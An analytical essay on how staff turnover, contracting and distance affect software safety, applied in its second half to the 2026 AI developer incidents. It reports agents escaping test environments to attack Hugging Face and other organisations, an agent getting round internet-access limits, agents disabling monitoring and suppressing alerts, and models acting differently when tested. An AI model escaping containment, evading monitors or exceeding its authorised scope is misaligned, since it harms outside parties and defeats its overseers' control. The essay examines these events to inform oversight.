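In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili tried to predict which parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista would fail after release. They used eight measures of the organisation behind each part and ignored the code. The measures included how many engineers had worked on the part, how many of those had since left the company, and how widely the work was spread across departments.

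They repeatedly fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the parts and tested it on the rest. *Precision* is the share of parts flagged by the model that really were prone to failure, and *recall* is the share of failure-prone parts that the model flagged. They compared the organisational measures with the usual technical ones:

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86% | 84% |
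| Amount of code changed | 79% | 80% |
| Complexity of the code | 79% | 66% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74% | 70% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 84% | 54% |
| Bugs found before release | 74% | 63% |

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 parts are prone to failure. A model that uses the organisational figures would flag about 390 parts, and 336 of them would be among the 400. Information about who worked where can therefore predict failures better than measures of the code or its tests.

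The figures don't show that departures caused the failures, because they come from all eight measures together. The number of people who have left a part also depends on how many ever worked on it, and more engineers work on large, important or troublesome parts. The number of departures could therefore help predict failures even if departures didn't cause them.

*Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), a later study of Vista and Windows 7 by Christian Bird and colleagues, looked more directly at inexperience with particular code. It counted the "minor contributors" to each part, people who had made less than 5% of its changes. Parts with many minor contributors had more failures, even after allowing for size and complexity. These people may have been experts elsewhere in Windows, so years in the profession evidently do not replace knowledge of the particular program. Again, problems in a part may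 have come first and attracted outsiders to repair it.

### Distance

Bird and colleagues also used Vista to study the effect of distance almost in isolation. For *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), they classified each part of the system by whether engineers in a single building had written most of it or the work was spread over a campus, a region or several continents, then compared failures after release. Parts written in several places failed only slightly more often, and the difference shrank further when the researchers accounted for the number of developers.

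Bird and colleagues checked whether managers had given the easier parts to distant offices, which would have hidden any harm from distance. They compared the parts' complexity, how much they changed and how thoroughly the tests covered them, and found little difference. These measures may not capture every kind of difficulty.

Microsoft had also removed many of the difficulties of working at a distance. The engineers all worked for the same company and used the same tools. Some of those at distant sites had worked at headquarters, so they knew whom to call. A supplier that has just won its first contract with an aircraft manufacturer has none of these advantages.

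Mockus, however, found that spreading work over several sites did reduce quality at Avaya. Narayan Ramasubbu and Rajesh Krishna Balan reached a similar conclusion in *Globally Distributed Software Development Project Performance* (2007), a two-year study of projects with highly disciplined processes, but found that structured engineering methods could offset much of the harm. Companies therefore seem able to avoid most of the harm from distance if they make the effort. None of these studies suggests that a program is dangerous because its developers live in different countries.

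### Teams that have worked together

In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Robert Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton studied an Indian company that writes software for clients abroad. All of its work is outsourced and most of it is done at a distance, so neither outsourcing nor distance can explain why some of its projects went better than others. They measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together before.

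Team familiarity falls quickly when somebody leaves. In a team of four where every pair has worked together twice, there are six pairs, so familiarity is 12 / 6 = 2. If a stranger replaces one member, only three of the pairs have worked together before, so replacing a quarter of the team halves its familiarity to 6 / 6 = 1.

Teams whose members had worked together more performed better, including by producing fewer defects and keeping closer to their estimates. Experience in a particular role, such as project manager, also helped, but total years at the company had no consistent effect. Huckman and Staats later reported in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2013) that a 50% increase in team familiarity went with 19% fewer defects.

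Managers may have kept successful teams together and broken up the bad ones, in which case familiarity would partly be a result of good work. They may also have saved the teams whose members knew each other best for important clients. Still, the finding fits what happened to the Shuttle group, whose members still knew one another after the group changed employers.

### Software from developing countries

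Rushby's remark that the developing world has no tradition of safety culture is plausible for avionics, since few countries had an avionics industry. But we can't tell from it whether companies there write worse software.

Michael Cusumano and colleagues compared 104 projects in *Software Development Worldwide* (2003). In the year after delivery, customers reported a median of 0.26 defects per thousand lines of code for Indian projects, 0.40 for American ones and 0.02 for Japanese ones. The projects were not a random sample. Many of the Indian ones came from the country's leading companies, and customers may have reported defects differently in each country. Even so, the results do not support the idea that moving work from the United States to India must increase defects.

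The Shuttle group was one of the inspirations for the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme that grades software organisations on how well they define and control their work. By the early 2000s, many of the organisations with the highest grade were in India, so a disciplined process can evidently be adopted far from where it began. But the grade is not evidence that an organisation understands aircraft hazards, because a company can earn the top grade writing billing software.

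### Why office software is only a proxy

These studies count defects in telephone systems, browsers, operating systems and business software. Such defects differ in several ways from dangerous faults in flight software.

Andy German's comparison of military aircraft software found that only about 1% of anomalies had any implications for safety. If losing experienced engineers mainly adds anomalies that don't affect safety, it could double the total without making the aircraft less safe.

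Flight software also goes through more checks than office software. A newcomer's mistake in a browser may reach users the next day. Under DO-178B, independent reviewers and testers have many chances to find a mistake in flight software before release, and the required documents preserve some of what a departing engineer knew. Turnover could therefore do less harm in avionics.

On the other hand, losing experienced engineers could do more harm, because those checks are good at catching code that doesn't match its requirements, while nearly all the known failures of flight software have come from the requirements themselves. A veteran who knows that a certain valve sticks in cold weather may be the only protection against a requirement that ignores it. If she left, the defect count wouldn't rise until a valve stuck. Several of the Shuttle's most dangerous errors also needed rare conditions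 to show up, such as two engines failing about a second apart.

Mockus, Bird and Huckman measured whether people knew the code, the organisation or each other, whereas Rushby was worried about people who don't know the hazard. Of the three things that outsourcing combines, inexperience has the strongest evidence against it in these studies, and distance has the weakest. But the studies support only a general belief that knowledge of the work matters, because none of them tested whether knowing how aircraft fail makes a programmer's work safer.

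### The boundary between companies

Most evidence about contract boundaries comes from accident investigations, which leave out the contracts that go well. This weakens the evidence, but two spaceflight cases are still useful because the companies involved were experienced.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and supplied a program that calculated the effect of firing its thrusters. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the results to navigate. The agreed specification required metric units, but the program used pound-force seconds. This made the figures wrong by a factor of 4.45, so the spacecraft flew too low over Mars.

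NASA's investigation board reported that the navigators noticed during the flight that the numbers didn't fit, but raised this informally instead of using the formal process for reporting problems. The navigation team was small. It had not helped to develop the spacecraft and did not know it well, which made the warning signs harder to interpret. Neither side of the contract caught the mistake earlier because each assumed that the other was following the specification.

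The first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, shows the danger of the off-the-shelf components that Rushby mentioned. The rocket's guidance units had worked well on Ariane 4, so the project reused their software. According to the inquiry board, the companies had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the units' specification. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, a number became too large for the space the program allowed for it. Both the main and the backup unit shut down, and the rocket broke up.

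The supplier had plenty of experience with guidance units but none with this rocket's trajectory, and the contract gave the supplier no reason to ask about it. An engineer at the rocket's manufacturer might have made the same mistake, but could have looked up the trajectory more easily.

The Shuttle work in 1984 was also contracted out, but it went differently. IBM's engineers had worked with NASA for years and knew what the boosters were supposed to do, and NASA was watching their work closely. The contract seems to matter less than whether the customer keeps enough people who understand the work, and whether a supplier's doubts reach them. Rushby's complaint that manufacturers no longer monitor their subcontractors closely may therefore be the most important part of his warning, although he had no data for it.

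### Outside designees

The part of the warning about designees is harder to judge. An outside consultant who visits at set stages will probably know less about a flight control program than someone who has worked on it for 15 years, and evidence from commercial software suggests that such familiarity is valuable. But because the consultant has other clients, he may find it easier to refuse approval than an employee whose manager decides her pay.

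Boeing's designees were employees who knew enough to question MCAS but did not take their questions to the FAA. An employee may be more likely to notice a fault, and a consultant more likely to report one they notice. To use invented numbers, if an employee notices half of all faults and reports 40% of those, while a consultant notices a quarter and reports 80%, each reports one fault in five. No study has compared the two kinds of designee, and a consultant who depends on a single company for most of his income could easily be worse at both noticing and reporting faults.

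## Whether AI developers have a safety culture

No American regulator has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release, so AI developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable of these models, have no equivalent of the FAA's designees. Outsiders learn how these companies treat danger mostly from incidents and former employees.

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He gave his reasons for leaving in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

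OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, which it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson objected that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time" (*AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). People Matters reports that he thought AI laboratories should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster.

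Robinson blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" (quoted in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*) rather than a lack of care among his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible. A reviewer at such a company might keep a doubt to herself because she has the next launch to prepare, even if she doesn't fear her manager.

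Some readers praised the essay for treating safety as a subject with an existing literature. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that others wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Robinson's finances don't affect whether he described the company accurately, and employees who still hold shares have a reason to keep quiet. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and he wrote after a summer of widely reported incidents.

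Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals), left in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He left before those incidents, so hindsight about them can't have influenced him. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) adds that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders. His statement comes from one side of a dispute and concerns OpenAI more than two years before Robinson left.

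A day before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal (凤凰网 quotes both). He is right, because dismissing someone for passing on a warning would teach everyone else to stay silent, whereas a dismissal for leaking a trade secret has little to do with safety. Bot Mutiny notes that the press has reported no connection between these departures and Robinson's.

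### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of this criticism stems from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. The state of California alleges that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

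OpenAI did not discover the attack itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* repeats OpenAI's own statement that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment.

If engineers continued testing to keep to a schedule after seeing that agents had got out, OpenAI had a weak safety culture in the narrow sense. If nobody noticed, the company may have lacked monitoring, staff on duty or experience in recognising the signs. The second explanation is more likely for the attack itself, because OpenAI is unlikely to have let its agents continue for days if it knew they were breaking into another firm. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, a Saturday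 to a Monday, so thin weekend staffing is one possible explanation. It is unclear whether engineers missed or ignored the earlier signs.

The state also complains that OpenAI gives its public models safeguards but deliberately leaves them out when experimenting. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer has to test a model without safeguards to find out the worst it can do. Test pilots deliberately stall aircraft for a similar reason, but they do it at a safe height and away from other traffic. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to provide that kind of separation.

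The attack happened during testing, so waiting longer to release the models to the public would not have prevented it. Robinson's criticism of iterative deployment therefore needs to cover testing as well. Unlike an aircraft in a wind tunnel, a capable agent may endanger people outside the test while its developer is still testing it.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the hack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents". *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* (The Standard) reports that he repeated the charge in his newsletter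 the following Sunday. No court had ruled on these allegations when he filed.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Other incidents in the complaint include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

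Nobody can say whether 80 is a high number without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The total also depends on what counts as an incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that count includes mere attempts to get past a safeguard. A company that monitors its agents more closely also finds more incidents. If two developers each lost control of agents 100 times in a year, one with good monitoring might find 80 cases while the other found ten. Comparing the totals would make the developer with better monitoring look less safe.

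Bonta's charge about culture is circular in the same way as the NTSB's finding about Uber. He infers a bad culture from missing safeguards, then uses that culture to explain why they were missing. If the case against OpenAI goes far enough, the company's internal messages may provide better evidence by showing whether anyone raised the earlier escapes before July and what answer they got. Investigators learned how Boeing's engineers had talked about MCAS only because Congress obtained Boeing's internal documents.

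California says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that 15 states had already asked the company for more openness. A company may refuse to hand over documents on its lawyers' advice, whatever its engineers believe, so this is better evidence of how OpenAI treats regulators than of how it treats danger.

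### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. It said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened safeguards in its research systems and set up a framework for finding and disclosing further cases (Smalley).

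On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic has made caution a large part of its public identity. If Anthropic and OpenAI have different cultures but similar incidents, something other than culture may be responsible, such as models becoming capable faster than anyone learns to contain them.

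The two companies could also share the same bad habits. Bonta blames a culture "at OpenAI", and trouble at Anthropic weakens that claim. But Robinson criticised the industry, so the same problem at another developer is further evidence for his view.

OpenAI also says that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so several times in 2026, and so did Anthropic:

| When | Developer | What it stopped | What came before |
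|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Breaches during its evaluations |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got round limits on internet access |
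| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table's cause for the September pause comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, while the Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

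These decisions required time and money, so they are some evidence that the developers have a safety culture. Uber's test group, by contrast, had reduced the number of operators in each car so that it could run more tests.

Three of the four, though, followed something that had already gone wrong outside the company or in a live training run. Robinson would not be surprised by any of them, because iterative deployment consists of stopping to make repairs after a failure. Anthropic's account is limited as evidence for the same reason. The company admitted its failures and gave up work because of them, which a company interested only in appearances might have avoided, but it did so only after the breaches.

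GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, since OpenAI withheld it because of its own test results, before any customer had used it. OpenAI's motive is still uncertain. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already facing investigations, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. To tell the motives apart, one would want to know how often safety staff got a delay they asked for when customers, journalists and regulators would never have noticed the need for it.

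### Incident reports and liability

Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He says the companies "don't know how – but other people do". How much those people could help depends on which of aviation's safety habits still work when designs change faster than they do in aviation.

Incident reports from one AI developer should help others. If a developer reports that a supposedly closed test environment had a way out, others can check their own environments for the same mistake, whatever models they are testing. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If Anthropic had noticed the first breach at once and told its competitors, OpenAI would have had about three months to check its own environments. AECL's customers needed the same kind of warning when the Therac-25 began to overdose patients.

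People need to trust that they won't suffer for reporting problems. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. The FAA funds the system and generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Federal law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence. Airlines still face lawsuits after crashes, but the investigation is separate from them.

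AI developers have no such separation, which is a problem in California's lawsuit because OpenAI itself supplied Bonta's most quotable number. Other developers may conclude that they should count fewer incidents or define them more narrowly. Rushby worried about the same effect when countries began to treat air accidents as crimes. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, pointed to civil and criminal liability when he rejected a proposal to slow development down, and added that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia sells most of the chips the laboratories use, so he has an interest in their not slowing down, but the point about liability doesn't depend on that. A confidential system for minor incidents, with ordinary liability for serious harm, would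 preserve the incentives to report incidents and to prevent them. It would need an agreed definition of an incident, which AI developers, unlike aviation, don't have.

### Independent review and layers of protection

An outside reviewer can ask who approved a test and what would happen if the isolation failed, even if the model is a week old. OpenAI commissioned an independent report on the July attack, which is more than AECL did after any of the Therac-25 overdoses. But METR, one of the research groups that examined the attack, described its work as an investigation of "agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". An inquiry into culture would have to interview the people who set up the test and those who were supposed to monitor it. A reviewer hired by the company usually can't demand evidence that the company doesn't want to hand over, as the NTSB can.

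A formal review process may achieve little by itself. When Bonta's office cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, it obtained a binding agreement that an internal committee would review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The attack happened the next year. The committee may have had no authority over tests on unreleased models, or it may have approved them. Either way, OpenAI could have fully met the requirement, which is the situation Rushby feared with companies that follow only the letter of DO-178B.

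Robinson's layers of protection could also carry over, if the layers are independent. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A monitor that an agent can switch off is not an independent layer, and neither is a second flight computer running the same faulty program. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. It deserves credit for publishing both findings, which California then used against it.

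### Models that last a few months

Downer argues that airliners became reliable through long experience with similar designs, and this part of the aviation model fits AI worst. Robinson oversaw 12 launches in 42 months at OpenAI, an average of at least one advanced model every three and a half months, whereas generations of aircraft are 10 or 20 years apart.

AI models do collect experience quickly, because millions of people can use one at the same time. Suppose people use a model for a total of ten million hours a day. It reaches a billion hours in 100 days, whereas the 22,000 jets that Daniels mentioned would need about 15 years. By Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case formula, a model that started with 1,000 hidden flaws would by then fail at most

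0.37 × 1,000 / 10⁹ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour

This would be a respectable rate for flight software, but at ten million hours a day it still means three or four failures daily. The formula also relies on two assumptions that favour AI. The first is that somebody recognises each flaw the first time it causes a failure, which did not happen with the escapes that California says preceded the July attack. The second is that engineers can remove one flaw without adding others. AI developers mostly change a model's behaviour by training it further, rather than by correcting a line of code as a programmer can, and they can't be sure what else has changed.

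A successor also replaces the model after three and a half months. An aircraft manufacturer can count flying hours from an old type towards a new one for the parts it has kept, but AI developers cannot do the same because nobody can say which of a model's behaviours have passed unchanged into the next one.

The *organisation's* lessons can last longer. A rule that someone must be on duty whenever agents run, or that an unexplained connection stops the test, would apply equally well to later models. Rushby noticed something similar in DO-178, whose parts on requirements aged better than those on programming. AI developers could therefore become experienced at running dangerous tests even though each product is new, provided they keep the people and records.

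### Releasing early in order to learn

Robinson's demand for near-perfection at the first attempt is hard to reconcile with his choice of aviation as a model. Airliners became safe as engineers learned from accidents, such as the loss of two Comets, which taught them about metal fatigue. Defenders of iterative deployment can say that they are taking the same approach.

OpenAI's defence is about society as well as the product. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI to cars. They argued that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safer, rather than keeping people off the roads. They think that if many people have access to AI, more can help build the institutions that will withstand its failures.

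The history of cars partly supports them. In the early 1920s, about 24 Americans died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, compared with little more than one today. Much of the modern road system solves problems that appeared only when millions of people drove, so nobody could have designed it in advance, but more than three million Americans died in the process.

There are two further arguments for early release. First, a company that releases a slightly better model every few months gives people a chance to notice trouble before the next one. If it kept its models secret for five years and then released the latest, everyone would have to adapt to the whole change at once. Second, laboratory tests are poor evidence of how models behave in use. Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them, and may act differently afterwards. He took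 this as a reason to wait for better science, but one could just as well conclude that developers can only find out through real use and would learn very little by waiting.

All this depends on surviving the lessons. When a car crashes, the other cars carry on, and engineers can study the wreck. The Bishop and Bloomfield model has the same condition built into it, since every flaw has to cause one failure before anybody can remove it. Suppose a model has *N* such flaws, and each first failure has a probability *q* of doing harm that nobody can undo. If the failures are independent, then

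P(no irreversible harm) = (1 − *q*)^*N*

With 100 flaws and a *q* of one in a thousand, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90%. If every new model brings another 100 flaws, that chance falls to 37% after ten models. At OpenAI's pace, ten models take less than three years. These numbers are invented, and *q* may be close to zero for present models. Most of the known incidents ended with repairs and apologies. Robinson's argument depends only on *q* rising as models become more capable, and he says that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any one reactor meltdown (Tom's Hardware).

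Altman and Pachocki could reply that wide use lowers *q* because it is how society builds its defences. That is plausible for fraud, or for hacking that a company can recover from, but much less plausible for a failure that destroys the defences themselves or spreads before anyone has understood it.

Test pilots avoid most of this difficulty by learning in small steps. They fly a new aircraft slowly and gently at first, and go a little faster on the next flight only if the results match what the engineers predicted. They still expect surprises, but try to keep each one small enough that they can land safely. An AI developer could do something similar by limiting what a model can reach, on the internet and inside the company, until its behaviour has matched predictions at the previous level. After July OpenAI promised "more isolated" test environments (Los Angeles Times), which is a step in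 that direction. The method fails if a model behaves well only while it is under test, because the measurements would not predict how it will behave at the next level. Robinson's demand for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching therefore matters as much as his demand for a different culture, since even a developer with the habits of the best nuclear plant might not know when its measurements are misleading.

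## Staff turnover, contractors and AI-written code at AI developers

An engineer who had watched several models pass a test and then misbehave might recognise a misleading test result. Few people at AI developers have worked there long enough to have seen this. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson wrote that after three and a half years at OpenAI he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI began in 2015, so a few colleagues could have been there three times as long.

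AI developers also give some of their testing to contractors and much of their programming to AI. Both could reduce what their own staff learn about how the systems fail.

### Growth and departures

Suppose a company doubles its headcount every year and nobody leaves. After three years it is eight times as large, so one employee in eight has three years' service. Now suppose that a fifth of the staff leave each year and the company hires enough people to keep doubling. The share with three years' service is then

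0.8³ / 2³ ≈ 0.064

or about 6%. With the same departures and no growth, it would be 51%. Growth divides the share of veterans by eight, while departures only halve it.

The best public figures come from outside firms that track people's careers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports the findings of Zeki Data, which used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured retention. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that its figures cover people hired from 2021 to early 2023, and give the share who were still at the company two years later. Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of how many people have three years' service:

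| Developer | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Still there after two years | Estimated share with three years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% | 67% | 7% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 80% | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 78% | 34% |

Zeki and SignalFire measured growth and retention, but the last column is only inferred from those figures. OpenAI keeps 67% of recruits for two years, or about 82% each year, so the estimate is (0.82 / 1.97)³ ≈ 0.07. Anthropic has the highest retention but the smallest estimated share of veterans, because it has grown fastest.

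The retention figures cover all employees, not just engineers, and a period before most of the growth. Recent recruits may also leave sooner than longer-serving staff. SignalFire (2026) found that large technology companies lose about 9% of their engineers a year, half the rate that the earlier figures imply for OpenAI's recruits. Using 9% for OpenAI raises the estimate from 7% to 10%. At the same departure rate, the figure for a company of constant size would be 75%.

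Zeki's data allow a partial check. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people in these roles for each one who left. If it grew by 97% that year, the people who left made up 0.97 / (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21% of its staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 7% for Anthropic, which hired 22 people for each one who left. SignalFire's retention figures imply about 18% for OpenAI and 11% for Anthropic, so the two sources roughly agree. On these numbers, about 5% of OpenAI's staff would have been there for three and a half years, so Robinson's remark is believable.

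DeepMind has more veterans to lose. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Slower hiring alone could cause this fall, but Nolan also names many long-serving people who left, including Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, after 27 years. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left.

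Years at one company would matter less if recruits had already worked with other dangerous technologies. Robinson wrote that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or running nuclear reactors. He can't have known everyone's background, but he worked on the safety reports and so was well placed to meet such people.

### Why safety staff left

According to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in February 2026 and warned publicly of the risks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit later that year and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Robinson also left in protest. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

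OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left in 2026. Their departures shouldn't be counted as protests unless their reasons are known. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists both among senior departures, along with the chief operating, revenue and marketing officers. Such a list can't show whether safety staff leave more often than others without figures for how many people worked in each group at the start of the year.

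A company loses much the same experience whether an employee resigns in protest or takes a better-paid job. Someone who has prepared 12 safety reports, for example, knows which questions were hard to answer last time. Resignations in protest do further damage if those who leave are the most willing to raise doubts.

### Staff who move to a rival

Much of this experience stays in the industry. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, lists Google as the most common source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

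An engineer who has seen an agent escape from a test at one company can insist on better isolation at the next. But she can't use her knowledge of which alerts her old colleagues tended to ignore, and her new colleagues don't yet know when to take her worries seriously. The studies of ordinary software teams suggest that such familiarity between colleagues matters a good deal. Her former employer may also require her to keep the incident secret.

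SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), so Anthropic probably learned more from OpenAI's mistakes through recruitment than OpenAI learned from Anthropic's. No one has measured whether a developer has fewer incidents after hiring people who experienced one elsewhere.

### Four developers and one outside tester

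A contractor that works for several developers can carry lessons between them, or spread a mistake to all of them. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, builds simulated computer networks in which developers test how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the model has to break into an invented company's machine and find secret information. In 2026 some of these simulations were unintentionally connected to the internet, and models attacked real organisations.

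The developers described the cause in different ways. Anthropic published its account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI published a statement (2026). Griffin and Metz report Meta's explanation in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, and The Irish Times reports Google's in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

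| Developer | Made public | What its models did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations' systems | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website with the same name as the invented target | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a weakness in an outside service | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
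| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies' systems | The model took real websites for part of the test |

Irregular confirmed that all four sets of breaches came from the same issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. OpenAI treats its July attack on Hugging Face as separate, though some news reports have conflated it with these breaches.

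Anthropic gives the fullest account of who did what. Irregular built the environments and chose the invented company whose name matched a real website. Anthropic's prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Anthropic writes that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests, or read more of the transcripts. It decided to make its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment to act but not an admission of sole blame. It isn't clear from the public statements which company had agreed to check that the environment was sealed.

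Meta's wording puts the fault on Irregular. But Meta learned of the breach only from Irregular, so Meta's own checks, if it had any, had also missed it.

Nobody noticed the open connection for about six months. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It missed some transcripts in that search, and in August it found a fourth breach, from January. This earlier date doubles the time before July in which a prompt warning could have helped other developers.

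### Whether the contract mattered

In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, "and third-party evaluations above all". This is the best evidence that the contract made a difference, because a large and expensive safety effort covered the company's own systems but not its supplier's.

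Anthropic later searched its internal test environments and found misconfigurations there too. Its models had used them, but none had led to a breach of an outside system. Its own engineers therefore make the same kind of mistake as a contractor's. The milder consequences may reflect better safeguards or luck, and these findings come from Anthropic's review of its own work.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is a useful comparison because it is also outside the developers. On 25 July it started an evaluation with internet access switched on so that models could download tools. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond what the institute had authorised. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

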